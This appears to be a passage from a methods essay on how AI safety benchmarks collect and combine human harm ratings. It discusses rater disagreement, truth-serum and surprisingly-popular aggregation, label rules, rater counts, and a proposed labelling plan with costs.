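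Completing laboratory tasks is also several steps away from hurting anyone. To estimate harm from task results, a benchmark builder has to estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how many victims there would be. Other subjects have measurable outcomes closer to the harm. For example, poison centres record overdoses, and a security team can run malicious code on an isolated machine to see whether it works.

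Researchers can partly check judgements of offence by asking the people a joke describes whether it upset them. The share who say yes is a fact about them, and it would correct a rater who had guessed their reaction wrongly. It would not settle whether they were right to be upset, or how much their distress should count against other people's amusement. It also doesn't measure indignity, because a text that describes disabled people as less than human may wrong them even if none of them reads it, and a person can grow so used to contempt that it no longer upsets them. No measurement could show that a rater who gives such a text 90 is closer to the truth than one who gives it 60.

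### Does harm have one correct label?

Some benchmark builders treat every item as having one correct label. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher chose the label when they could not agree. At a later stage, three workers voted, and the researcher settled the 4.2% of cases where all three differed. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) goes further by writing a detailed definition of each category, called a constitution, and asking whether a conversation fits it. On this view, a rater who disagrees has usually misapplied the definition.

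When three people labelled conversations for non-violent crime, they disagreed on 301 in every 1,000. Three language models given the same constitution disagreed on only 84. In the 91 cases where the human and AI majorities differed, the study found that people had often chosen only a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when the conversation belonged in both. Such errors have nothing to do with moral outlook. The detailed definition helped much less for harassment, with disagreement on 38 conversations against 43.

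Models with similar training can share errors. A harm label is also correct only relative to a definition of harm, and people who disagree about harm can disagree about what that definition should say.

Others hold that several answers to the same item can be legitimate. Jafari and colleagues describe the disagreement between their three psychiatrists as normative, meaning that it came from different principles of good care rather than from mistakes. But the psychiatrists worked separately, and the study did not test whether they would change their scores after hearing each other's reasons. One psychiatrist wanted patients to be reminded that they are talking to an AI. Whether such reminders help patients is partly a question about outcomes, which a trial could inform.

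Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that dissent is valuable even when a task has a right answer, because people with different experience hold different evidence. A majority vote can discard the judgement of whoever knows most, as it would have discarded the pharmacist's in the painkiller example. Fazelpour and Fleisher also warn against assuming that every member of a marginalised group has this kind of knowledge, since it comes from experience and reflection, not from membership alone.

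Most plausibly, some harms are mostly matters of fact, others are mostly matters of value, and many are both. It is hard to tell which are which, and the amount of disagreement is a poor guide. In *DisaBench*, raters disagreed about 27% of answers overall. The rate was highest, at 33%, for both denial of human rights, which sounds like a matter of values, and harmful advice related to identity, part of which should be open to factual checks. In the study that used constitutions, people disagreed about hate speech in 23 of every 1,000 conversations and about non-violent crime in 301, but that may only be because few of the conversations came close to hate speech.

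We can tell a shared fact from shared tastes better by asking whether reasons change people's ratings, and whether an outcome could prove those ratings wrong, than by measuring how much people disagree. These two tests can give different results for different parts of one judgement. Ruth would accept the pharmacist's correction about the dose, and hospital records could show that she had underrated the danger, but neither would settle how she should weigh that danger against an adult's right to know.

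## Asking each rater more than one question

Ruth's score for the painkiller answer mixes a judgement of fact with a judgement of value. A bid in an auction can also mix the two, and economists have worked out how much information about each can be lost when they are combined in one number.

### One number for two judgements

Goeree and Offerman (1999), in *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, model bidders who each know two things. Suppose that firms are bidding for a stall at a fair. Each has its own estimate of the sales the stall will bring, which would be the same for any firm, and each knows its own cost of running it. The model sets the true sales equal to the average of the n firms' estimates, so before paying for the stall, the winner gains

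average of all estimates − own cost.

A firm's own information enters this only through

(own estimate / n) − own cost,

so it bases its bid on that single figure.

Suppose one firm estimates sales of $100,000 and has a cost of $20,000, while another estimates $80,000 and has a cost of $10,000. Half the estimate minus the cost is $30,000 for both, so they bid the same. Sales will be $90,000 whoever wins, so the firm with the lower cost would make better use of the stall. But if the first firm had estimated $102,000, it would have won despite its higher cost. Goeree and Offerman show that this kind of waste grows as the common value becomes more uncertain. It shrinks when more firms bid, since each firm's own estimate then counts for less. Adding raters who work alone doesn't have this effect.

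Now suppose Lena and Tom both give the painkiller answer 60. Lena rates the danger of the dose at 80 but subtracts 20 because she thinks adults are entitled to medical information. Tom rates the danger at 45 but adds 15 because he thinks chatbots should not recommend drugs at all. If a pharmacist then convinces them both that the danger is 70, Lena's score falls to 50 and Tom's rises to 85.

No one could have predicted this from the two 60s. A second question, about how dangerous the dose is to someone who takes it, would have produced answers of 80 and 45. Subtracting these from the overall scores gives the personal parts, −20 and +15. The builder could then average the estimates of danger and check them against medical evidence without also averaging the two people's values.

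This works only if people can keep the two judgements apart. If a third of Tom's disapproval carries over into his answer about the danger, he says 50 instead of 45, and the subtraction gives 10 points of disapproval instead of 15.

### When people have a stake in the answer

An auctioneer could also ask bidders for both figures, but they might lie. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) prove in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that payments generally can't prevent this if the auctioneer also wants the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total value.

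One of their examples resembles the problem of harm ratings. Two bidders each have information with a private part and a common part, and the object is worth a bidder's own private part plus both common parts. (In the original, a weight multiplies the common parts.) Suppose a bidder's private part is 10 and her common part is 30, or her private part is 30 and her common part is 10. Winning is worth the same to her in both cases, so any report that serves her well in one serves her equally well in the other. If her rival's private part is 20, efficiency requires the rival to win in the first case and her to win in the second, but no payment rule can make her chance of winning depend on which case holds.

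Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem covers a harder case, in which each person's signal has one part for each possible outcome. Values are weighted sums of signals, and signals are independent between people. Suppose a scheme always picks the efficient outcome, and honesty is each person's best strategy when everyone else is honest. Then for any two outcomes A and B that could both occur,

effect of her signal on her own value under A / the same under B

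must equal

effect of her signal on total value under A / the same under B.

This holds if values are private or if each signal affects everyone equally. For almost all other weights it fails, no matter how large the payments are. If each person's signal is a single number, a much looser condition is enough for it to hold.

The theorem is about incentives, and most paid raters gain nothing by lying, so it does not prevent a benchmark builder from learning both parts from them. But a rater who wants chatbots to stop discussing drugs has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and a second question gives that rater another chance to do so.

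The theorem also depends on signals being independent. *Efficient Auction Mechanisms with Interdependent Valuations and Multidimensional Signals* shows that when they are not, an efficient auction is possible under very general conditions. The auction adds payments to the bidders to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. People who judge the same item usually have related information, and some ways of rewarding honest answers rely on this.

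### Harm to oneself and harm to others

For *Just a strange pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people two questions about AI-generated images: "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" The 1,000 images came from a collection designed to provoke harmful output, and each was shown with its prompt. Each person rated about 50 images on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers recruited men and women from five ethnic groups and three generations.

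| Group | Own view | Others' view | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The gap was significantly smaller for women than for men, and larger for white raters than for other raters. Wang and colleagues tested whether women's scores were higher because many of the images sexualised women. They removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images, and the difference between women and men barely changed. Removing 200 images about race and nationality also barely changed the differences between ethnic groups.

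The groups also differed less on the second question. The averages of the ethnic groups span 0.39 points for their own view and 0.20 for others' view, and the difference between women and men falls from 0.21 to 0.08. Individual raters also agreed more on the second question, with an agreement score of 0.658 against 0.568 on the first, although the paper's text reports the reverse. We would expect this if people answer the first question with their own reaction and the second with an estimate of something they all have in common.

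But the estimates were probably too high. If men and women are equally represented, the panel's own scores averaged about 0.88, while its predictions for others averaged 1.17. Both can be right only if "others" are more sensitive than the panel. Some raters may have had such people in mind, since their comments mention trauma survivors and women who have experienced harassment. Wang and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whom raters were imagining, or whether different groups imagined different people.

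The researchers call the second score "harm-to-other", but the question is about what other people would think, which can differ from how much the answer would harm them. A pharmacist should say that most people would find the painkiller answer fairly harmless, even though it could hurt them badly. To learn about the harm itself, a builder has to ask about it directly, for example with a question about how likely the answer is to injure someone who follows it.

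It also helps if the question names the people at risk. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), 828 raters judged how toxic a post would be to a particular identity group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters outside the group may still guess wrongly. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the prompt contained a racial slur against Black people. All the non-Black raters labelled the image unsafe, while all the Black raters labelled it safe.

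### The Bayesian truth serum

A builder can ask raters what percentage of others would call an item harmful, instead of how harmful others would find it, and then compare the predictions with the actual votes. In 2004 Dražen Prelec used such predictions in the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule meant to elicit truthful answers "in situations where objective truth is unknowable" (quoted in a review by Lehmann, 2024).

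The serum relies on a person's own opinion being evidence about other people's opinions. Take the question about how to kill a child process, which is about computing but sounds alarming. Suppose raters know that 90% of people flag a question like this when it really is harmful, and 60% flag it when it only sounds harmful. Before reading it closely, they think the probability that it is harmful is 4/7. A rater who then finds it harmful raises that probability to 2/3 and expects 80% of people to flag it. A rater who finds it harmless lowers the probability to 1/4 and expects 67.5% to flag it. Each rater therefore expects their own answer to be more common than the other rater expects it to be.

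A rater's score has two parts:

log(actual share giving her answer / predicted share for that answer)

\+ α × sum over the possible answers of [actual share × log(her predicted share / actual share)].

The predicted share in the first line is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and α sets how much it counts. If α = 1, the panel's scores add up to zero.

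Suppose 60% of a large panel flag the question. The geometric means of the predictions are 74.7% for "harmful" and 24.3% for "not harmful". Using natural logarithms, the first part of the score is −0.22 for raters who flagged the question and +0.50 for those who did not. With α = 1, adding the second part lowers these scores to −0.32 and +0.49.

Raters who flagged the question lose in this case, but they could not have known they would. If the probability that the question is harmful is 2/3, a rater expects a first part of +0.02 if she honestly answers "harmful" and −0.33 if she lies. Likewise, a rater who finds the question harmless does better on average by saying so.

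This reasoning assumes a very large panel whose members start from the same beliefs and update them correctly. In a small panel, a rater's own answer noticeably changes the share that the formula compares it with. Few raters would understand the logarithms, and Lehmann's review suggests that simpler payment rules may be easier to test and apply.

Even when the serum works, it makes answers honest but doesn't separate the shared part of a judgement from the personal part. Lena and Tom could both honestly answer "harmful" for different reasons.

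### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same predictions to choose an answer. Their rule picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. In the example, 60% said "harmful", but the average prediction was

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67.5% = 75%.

"Not harmful" got more votes than expected, so the rule picks it. This is correct, since 60% is the share of raters who flag a question when it only sounds harmful. A majority vote would have labelled the question harmful.

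Nobody is sure whether the item is harmful, so every prediction lies between 60% and 90%, and so does the average. The actual share is 60% if the item is harmless, which is below the average prediction, and 90% if it is harmful, which is above it.

People don't need to know the two percentages for the rule to work. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also knew that many others would get it wrong. Similarly, a programmer who reads the question about child processes knows both what it means and how it sounds to non-programmers.

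Predictions can therefore expose an error that most raters share, which votes alone cannot, but only if some raters recognize the error. If nobody on the panel knows the safe dose of the painkiller, nobody can predict that the others will underrate the harm.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge. The skin lesion questions are the most similar to harm labelling. Twenty-five dermatologists judged from photographs whether lesions were malignant, and biopsies had already shown which ones were.

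The rule works best with large panels. With three raters and the percentages in the example, an item counts as harmful under the rule only if all three say it is. The rule is wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 29% for a majority vote. With thirty raters, the rule is wrong about 2% of the time. A majority vote is wrong about 37% of the time, because it usually flags the items that only sound harmful.

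### When the minority has different values

The proof assumes that the question has one correct answer, that people differ only in their information, and that everyone needs the same strength of evidence before choosing an answer. Harm ratings often break these assumptions.

Suppose the item is a joke about religion that everybody fully understands, and 60% of people object to it on principle. People tend to assume that others share their views, so the objectors predict a higher rate of objection (80%) than the rest do (67.5%). These are the same numbers as in the question about child processes, so the rule again picks "not harmful". But this time the minority doesn't know anything that the majority has missed. The rule picks "not harmful" only because people overestimated how many would object.

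If the average prediction had been 50%, the rule would have picked "harmful", even with everyone's opinion of the joke unchanged. The label would depend on how well people know their neighbours' opinions. As with bids, the same data could be explained by either a shared fact or a difference in tastes.

Prelec told Princeton Engineering that people who expect to be in the minority "deserve some extra attention". That makes sense for the Harrisburg question, but someone with unusual values also expects to be in the minority. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for panel decisions about artistic merit, where tastes may well differ. Their test on art asked for market prices, which are facts. They also asked people whether they personally liked each work and how many others would, but did not use those answers in the paper.

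The image study suggests that the rule could also be biased in one direction. If raters generally overestimate how harmful others find things, "harmful" will often get fewer votes than predicted, and the rule will choose "not harmful" too often. A rater could also manipulate the label by submitting a false prediction. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying raters according to the truth serum.

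A limited search for trials from 2025 and 2026 found none that used the Bayesian truth serum or the surprisingly popular rule for safety or toxicity labels. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) instead uses the serum to train language models, scoring responses in groups of 64.

Predictions may be more useful for interpreting individual ratings than for choosing labels. Omar and Ruth gave the painkiller answer almost the same score, 46 and 45. Suppose each also predicts the average score, and Omar says 48 while Ruth says 62. Ruth knows her view is unusual, so her score is probably not a mistake. Omar thinks his score is ordinary, so he may have read the answer carelessly. But a pharmacist who rates the answer 75 and predicts 58 also knows her view is unusual, so the builder has to ask raters for their reasons to tell special knowledge from special values.

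### Reasons

Raters in the image study could explain their scores in comments, and they wrote 5,372. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint. Some comments described the paint as blood, while another pointed out that the prompt made clear it was paint. A rater who objects because she sees blood may change her mind when someone points out the prompt, so her objection depends at least partly on a fact. Other comments show that people were answering a different question. One rater wrote that the image was harmless but the prompt "definitely" was not, although the instructions were to prioritise the image.

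Comments like these can help sort departures into mistakes, misunderstandings of the task and differences in values. But raters commented on only 16.8% of the images they rated, and a third of raters never commented. Optional comments therefore overrepresent people with more to say. Asking raters for a reason on a random sample of items would avoid this.

Someone also has to classify the reasons. Wang and colleagues used a language model to find moral themes in the comments, such as care for others or purity, and found that several themes were associated with higher harm scores. But on a test set of online posts, the model missed 58% of those about care and 80% of those about purity. Most of the posts it labelled as about purity were mislabelled.

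Answers to structured questions are easier to compare. In *ToxiREX*, annotators first decide whether a comment is toxic, and then choose from fixed options what it conveys, such as whether it involves future harm and who would suffer it. The software turns their choices into a plain sentence, for example that an individual will be harmed. Two annotators whose sentences differ have read the comment differently. If their sentences match but they still disagree about how harmful the comment is, their values may differ.

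### A written policy beside a personal view

A builder can also ask raters whether an item breaks a written policy and, separately, how harmful they personally think it is. Ruth might say that the painkiller answer breaks a rule against dangerous medical advice and still rate its harm at 45. If two raters disagree about whether an item breaks the policy, the builder can look for the cause in the policy's wording. If they agree on that but disagree about the harm, rewriting the policy won't resolve their disagreement.

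Some studies ask raters only whether content breaks a policy. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs of social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a policy resembling that of X, formerly Twitter. Their answers can't show whether they agreed with the policy. No study found in the limited search asked raters for both a policy judgement and a personal one on the same items.

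A simple trial could show whether answering one question changes a rater's answer to the other. The builder would randomly assign raters to answer the policy question, the personal question or both, then compare the groups. Raters who want to seem consistent may, for example, be reluctant to call an item harmless just after saying that it breaks the rules.

If the extra question doubles the time per item, a budget for ten raters pays for only five. In the invented example, this would lower the reliability of the average from 0.88 to 0.79. Asking both questions on only one item in ten would add about 10% to the cost and still show how much the two kinds of judgement differ across the benchmark as a whole.

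## Choosing the label a benchmark publishes

Most users want a single label per item to score a model against, however many ratings and extra questions a builder collects. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

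The label can depend on the rule used to combine the ratings. The painkiller answer's three ratings make it safe by majority vote but harmful by average. It is also harmful if a single objection is enough, and a builder who drops disputed items would leave it out.

### What each rule keeps

| Rule | What it keeps | What it loses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The side of the cut-off that most raters chose | Loses the distance from the cut-off and the minority's view |
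| Mean | c, plus a little of each rater's a, p and e | Loses the spread of opinion |
| Harmful if any rater says so | c, plus the a, p and e of the highest rater | Loses everyone else's view |
| Full distribution of ratings | c and the spread around it | Doesn't show whether a, p or e caused the spread |
| Separate labels by group | c, plus each group's shared view | Loses individual views; adds noise if groups are small |
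| Dropping disputed items | c for items that people agree about | Loses the other items |

None of these rules separates true harm from shared bias.

A majority vote does little damage when people nearly always agree. For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators applied written guidelines to 3,000 model answers and all three agreed on 92% of them, so the vote settled only 250 labels. Voting matters more when annotators are divided. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that a majority vote excludes a minority's view completely, while an average only weakens it. If Ruth had scored the painkiller answer 5 instead of 45, the vote would have been the same, but the average would have fallen from 52.3 to 39. The average therefore responds more to strong convictions, but also to careless extreme scores.

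*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that hard labels make models overconfident on the items people dispute. Its evidence comes from one data set of social media posts and one type of model, and it presents the extension to safety benchmarks as a hypothesis.

### The highest of several ratings

Calling an item harmful if any rater does creates the closest thing in labelling to a winner's curse. Suppose an item's population average is 50 and raters' scores follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 20, the spread that p and e produce together in the invented example.

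| Raters | Average of the highest score | The same rater's average on another day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 61 |
| 5 | 73 | 65 |
| 10 | 81 | 69 |
| 20 | 87 | 73 |

With five raters, the highest score is 23 points above the population average. Passing noise makes up 150 of the 400 units of variance, so it accounts for three-eighths of the excess, or about 9 points. The other 14 or so come from the rater's lasting view. If the question is factual, that part is probably an error too. If it is a matter of taste, the rater does object that strongly, but the label reflects the most sensitive person on the panel.

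A rule that flags an item if any rater objects also becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each rater wrongly flags a harmless item 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, a panel of five flags it 23% of the time and a panel of ten 40%. The benchmark's builder can reduce these errors by asking whoever objected to judge the item again later. If an objection counts only when the same person repeats it, and the repeat errors are also independent, a panel of five wrongly flags the item 1.2% of the time.

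The rule makes most sense for finding items that need a closer look. A single objector may be a pharmacist who knows the safe dose, and sending the item to a specialist is worth the effort to avoid labelling a dangerous answer as safe.

*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of risks in a Korean setting, shows how much the rule for combining judgements can matter even with only two AI judges. On its culturally specific items, 12 models gave unsafe answers 30.9% of the time on average if one judge's objection was enough to count an answer as unsafe, and 13.8% if both had to object. On its more general items, the figures were 37.9% and 19.2%. The order of the models stayed roughly the same on the culturally specific items, where the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95. It changed more on the general items, where the correlation was 0.69 and a second statistic in the paper implies that about 16 of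 the 66 pairs of models swapped places. The paper's conclusion that the rule changes the rates but not the order therefore roughly holds only for the culturally specific items.

A builder can publish scores under both a strict and a lenient rule for combining annotators' labels. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) examined image labels. Counting any annotator's mark, and requiring at least half or three-quarters of annotators to agree, seemed to give the lower and upper limits of an algorithm's measured performance. If two models' score ranges don't overlap, the choice of rule is unlikely to decide which one looks better.

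### Dropping disputed items

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Some saw low agreement as a fault to fix before a benchmark could be valid, while others saw it as a sign that people hold different views of safety. Builders who see it as a fault have a reason to remove disputed items. *Between Rigor and Reality* notes that 94% of the benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues disclosed uncertainty about their labels, and that many set a minimum level of agreement to exclude borderline cases.

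*HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test cases for hate speech detectors, is a mild example. Five annotators judged each of 3,901 cases, and in 22 cases fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label. The builders removed these 22. To avoid under-representing hate against some groups, they also removed every case generated from the same templates, bringing the total to 173. The loss was small because they had written the cases to be clear.

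Dropping items on which raters disagree has a larger effect on a benchmark with many borderline items. Suppose half the items are clear, with 95% of people giving the same answer, and half are disputed, with people split 60–40. Two people chosen at random would agree on about 71% of items. The builder asks three raters about each item and keeps only the items on which all three agree.

The three raters agree on all the remaining items, but only because the builder kept only the items on which they agreed. Two new raters would agree on 81% of these items. About a quarter of the remaining items are still disputed, and the three raters agreed on them by chance. For 23% of these disputed items, the published label is the minority's answer.

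The benchmark has also become easier. A safety filter that matches the population's majority answer on 95% of clear items and 60% of disputed ones would match it on 77.5% of the original items and 86% of the remaining ones. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that offensive-language classifiers did much worse on test items that divided annotators. On the most divided items, the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was only 0.574. The paper warns that a test set without such items can make a system look better than it is.

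A builder can instead keep these items and mark them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, publishes three labels: safe, unsafe and disputed. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) turns the votes of three AI judges into five ordered levels. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) plans to keep items that no procedure can settle as test cases for ambiguity. In ASSEBench, a benchmark of AI agents' actions, each record has one human label from a strict procedure and another from a lenient one. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) counts a record as ambiguous when the two labels differ. Comparing them shows whether the answer depends on how strictly people apply the rules, which disagreement among raters who use one standard cannot show.

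### Publishing every rating

An item that every rater scores 50 has the same average as one that half the raters score 0 and half score 100. The full distribution shows the difference, but it doesn't show whether the raters would split the same way if they scored the second item again. The ratings are therefore more useful if each one carries a persistent identifier for the rater. Other researchers can then adjust for how severely each rater scores, use any repeated ratings, and choose the label by whichever rule they prefer.

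One objection to publishing individual ratings is privacy. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* plans to publish no individual votes or demographic details. A benchmark builder can replace names with random codes and record only broad demographic groups, but someone who knows a rater well might still recognise her from unusual answers to sensitive questions. Sharing individual ratings only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone would reduce that risk.

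Publishing individual ratings also doesn't ensure that models will represent unusual raters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models that predict a particular person's answers and found larger errors for people who disagreed more with everyone else. Some of those people may have been careless, which would make their answers harder to predict.

A pooled label favours the larger group. Separate labels for each group avoid this but need many more raters. In the invented example, the average of ten people from one group has a typical error of about 6 points, so two groups' averages can easily differ by 10 points by chance.

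### How many raters a comparison needs

The number of ratings per item also affects whether a benchmark can be used to distinguish between two models. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this by simulating human ratings with averages and spreads similar to those in real data sets. They drew model A's answers from the same distributions as the human ratings and model B's from slightly distorted ones, so A was better by construction. They then checked whether a significance test would detect A's advantage.

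Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between a model's scores and people's. With 1,000 items, a comparison based on MAE needed at least 25 raters per item. For a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with as many as 100 raters each, instead of the usual three to five, often helped.

These simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, but a strict rater is strict about every item. If the same ten people rate all 500 items in the invented example, their average severity typically shifts the benchmark's overall mean by 3.2 points, and adding items doesn't reduce this shift. If a different person gave each rating, the typical shift would be only 0.14 points.

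In May 2026, Pandita and Welty measured the effect of such habits by repeatedly drawing samples from real ratings. They used the DICES conversations that every rater had judged. One procedure drew a set of raters and kept each person's answers across all the sampled items. The other drew raters separately for each item, so no rater's habits carried over from one item to the next. They altered 30% of model B's ratings at random and looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to detect model A's advantage.

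| Measure | Habits ignored | Habits modelled |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Wins (share of items on which A is closer to people) | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Accuracy against the most common label | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Precision | 50,000 ratings, 1 per item | Not reached with 50,000 |

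The number of ratings per item is the one that gave the clearest result at that total, not a strict minimum. Pandita and Welty tried only a few values between 10 and 100, so the rise from 40 to 100 for MAE is approximate. The effect of modelling habits is easier to see when they altered only 20% of B's ratings. It raised the total needed for MAE from 1,000 to 2,500, and for accuracy from 25,000 to more than 50,000, the largest total they tested.

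Whether to add raters or items depends on the measure, because some measures discard information. Accuracy reduces an item's ratings to the most common label. If 70 of 100 raters call an item unsafe, another 50 raters will almost never change that label, so the money is usually better spent on more items. MAE uses the proportion itself, which becomes more precise with every rater. Homan and colleagues give a similar explanation for wins, where a small change in two models' errors rarely changes which model has the smaller error.

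This reasoning doesn't predict the best number of raters for every data set. In DICES, wins did best with 100 raters per item. Accuracy needed 40, perhaps because opinion was so divided that a small panel often got the most common label wrong. When raters' habits were modelled for a set of toxic comments rated in batches, accuracy did best with one rater per comment and MAE with 20.

Both studies also made model B worse by adding random errors, whereas real models tend to make systematic ones. At 100 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover just ten conversations, which may be enough to detect a difference between two models but not to test many kinds of harm.

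### Rater equivalence

A filter that agrees with human labels 80% of the time may be poor or excellent, depending on how often people agree with each other. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose measuring a classifier by the number of human raters it is worth, which they call its rater equivalence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Set aside one rater's labels, score the classifier against them, and average the results over many choices of rater.
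2. Combine the labels of one, two, three or more other people, and score each of these panels against the same set-aside raters.
3. Find the smallest panel that scores at least as well as the classifier.

In the invented example, one rater's scores correlate at 0.43 with another rater's. That correlation rises to 0.54 for the average of three raters, 0.62 for ten, and 0.65 for an unlimited panel. A filter with a correlation of 0.55 therefore predicts another rater's scores slightly better than the average of three raters does.

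Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three real systems. A classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia predicted people's labels as well as 4.2 raters did, and as well as 7.6 once they had adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. A classifier of news credibility did only as well as 0.48 raters. Reddit's vote totals predicted which of two images people would prefer about as well as 2.4 people did, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes. A poor method of combining people's labels makes a classifier look better than it is. For example, treating the share of votes in a small panel as a probability raises the Reddit figure to 11.4.

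They score against one person at a time because a majority vote hides how divided people are. Suppose 90% of people agree about half the items and 55% agree about the rest:

| | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority on clear items | 90% | 80% |
| Matches the majority on divided items | 50% | 70% |
| Score against the majority's labels | 70% | 75% |
| Average score against one person | 66% | 63% |

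Y matches the majority label more often than X does, but X agrees more often with a randomly chosen person. This is because most of X's mistakes are on divided items, where 45% of people share its answer, while more of Y's are on clear items, where only 10% of people share its answer.

This argument treats each person's label as a valid judgement rather than an imperfect reading of true harm. If an item has a true level of harm and a mistake is equally bad however obvious the item was, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against the truth. They prove that when nobody knows the truth, no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score. In their example, labels are 90% correct and a classifier agrees with them 90% of the time. The classifier could be perfect, or it could share all the raters' mistakes and be only 80% accurate.

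The shared bias in the invented example has the same effect. A filter that predicted true harm exactly would have a correlation of 0.59 with a single rater, giving it a rater equivalence of between five and six. A filter that had also learned the raters' shared bias would outperform every finite panel. A high rater equivalence is therefore good evidence that a filter judges as people do, but little evidence that those people are right.

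Comparisons with human raters also become too easy for an AI judge to pass when the raters disagree a lot. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether an AI judge can replace human raters, found that a judge answering at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1. It recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In its simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did.

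### A labelling plan for a small benchmark

The plan below combines the methods described so far. It is not a published protocol, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for a benchmark of 200 AI answers, half about medicine and half about computer security. Its precision figures use the variances from the invented example, so a builder should check them with a small pilot.

1. **Crossed ratings.** Twenty people from the population the benchmark is meant to represent, ten from each of two groups, score every answer from 0 to 100. They work alone, see the items in random order and keep the same anonymous code throughout. Once the builder has removed severity, the averages have a reliability of 0.94 and a typical error of 4.5 points.
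2. **Anchor items.** The raters also score 40 anchors, 20 from each subject, without knowing which they are. Specialists have already set their harm from evidence such as overdose records or tests of the code. The anchors measure each subject's average shared bias to within about 1.4 points.
3. **Repeats.** A week later, everyone scores 20 of the items again. Ten are a random selection, which measures the variance of passing noise to within about 10%. The other ten are those that divided the panel most. Some will look less divided the second time, because noise helped to put them on the list.
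4. **A second question.** For 40 items, raters also say how much danger someone would be in if they acted on the answer. This separates their estimates of fact from their views about what chatbots should say.
5. **A rule chosen in advance.** The label is "harmful" if the average, after correction for the subject's bias, is above 50. The builder marks an item "uncertain" if the average is within 9 points of the cut-off, and "divided" if the repeats show a lasting split. More raters would help with the first kind of item but not the second.

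For the painkiller answer, the published record might look like this:

| Published information | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Harmful, divided | The rule chosen in advance |
| Average, severity removed | 58, give or take 4.5 | c |
| Average after the correction from medical anchors | 68 | An estimate of h |
| Raters who scored it above 50 | 13 of 20 | The split |
| Raters on the same side of 50 a week later | 15 of 20 | How far the split lasts |
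| Averages of the two groups | 54 and 62, each give or take 6 | Group views, too imprecise here to show a difference |
| Average estimate of the danger | 55 | The factual part of the judgement |

The corrected average of 68 is close to the true 70, but the correction relies on this answer having the same bias as the medical anchors. The builder should also publish the anchors' sources and say who the raters were, because a different population of raters could produce a different c.

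### The cost

Each person gives 300 answers: 240 first ratings, 20 repeats and 40 answers to the second question. The PluriHarms raters took about 26 seconds per prompt. At that speed, 20 people would need 43 hours in total, which would cost about $520 at the $12 an hour that *BabelSafe* paid. Three ratings for each of the 200 items would cost about $52, so the plan costs ten times as much, not counting pay for the specialists who set the anchors.

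On a large benchmark, a builder can apply the full plan to a random sample of items. At the same rate, three ratings for each of 10,000 items would cost about $2,600, and applying the full plan to 200 of those items would add 20% to the cost. The sample would show how reliable the other labels are and how much of the disagreement is likely to last. The builder could also use it to make corrections for whole subjects, but not for single items outside the sample.

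Expert raters cost far more, but the usual practice of getting them to agree is also expensive. A developer of a mental health benchmark told Li, Tang and colleagues that this had taken many training sessions with group discussions, which were extremely hard to organise, and several rounds of annotation. Experts who rate independently don't need these meetings, and their first answers stay separate, so the builder can still measure how much they disagree.

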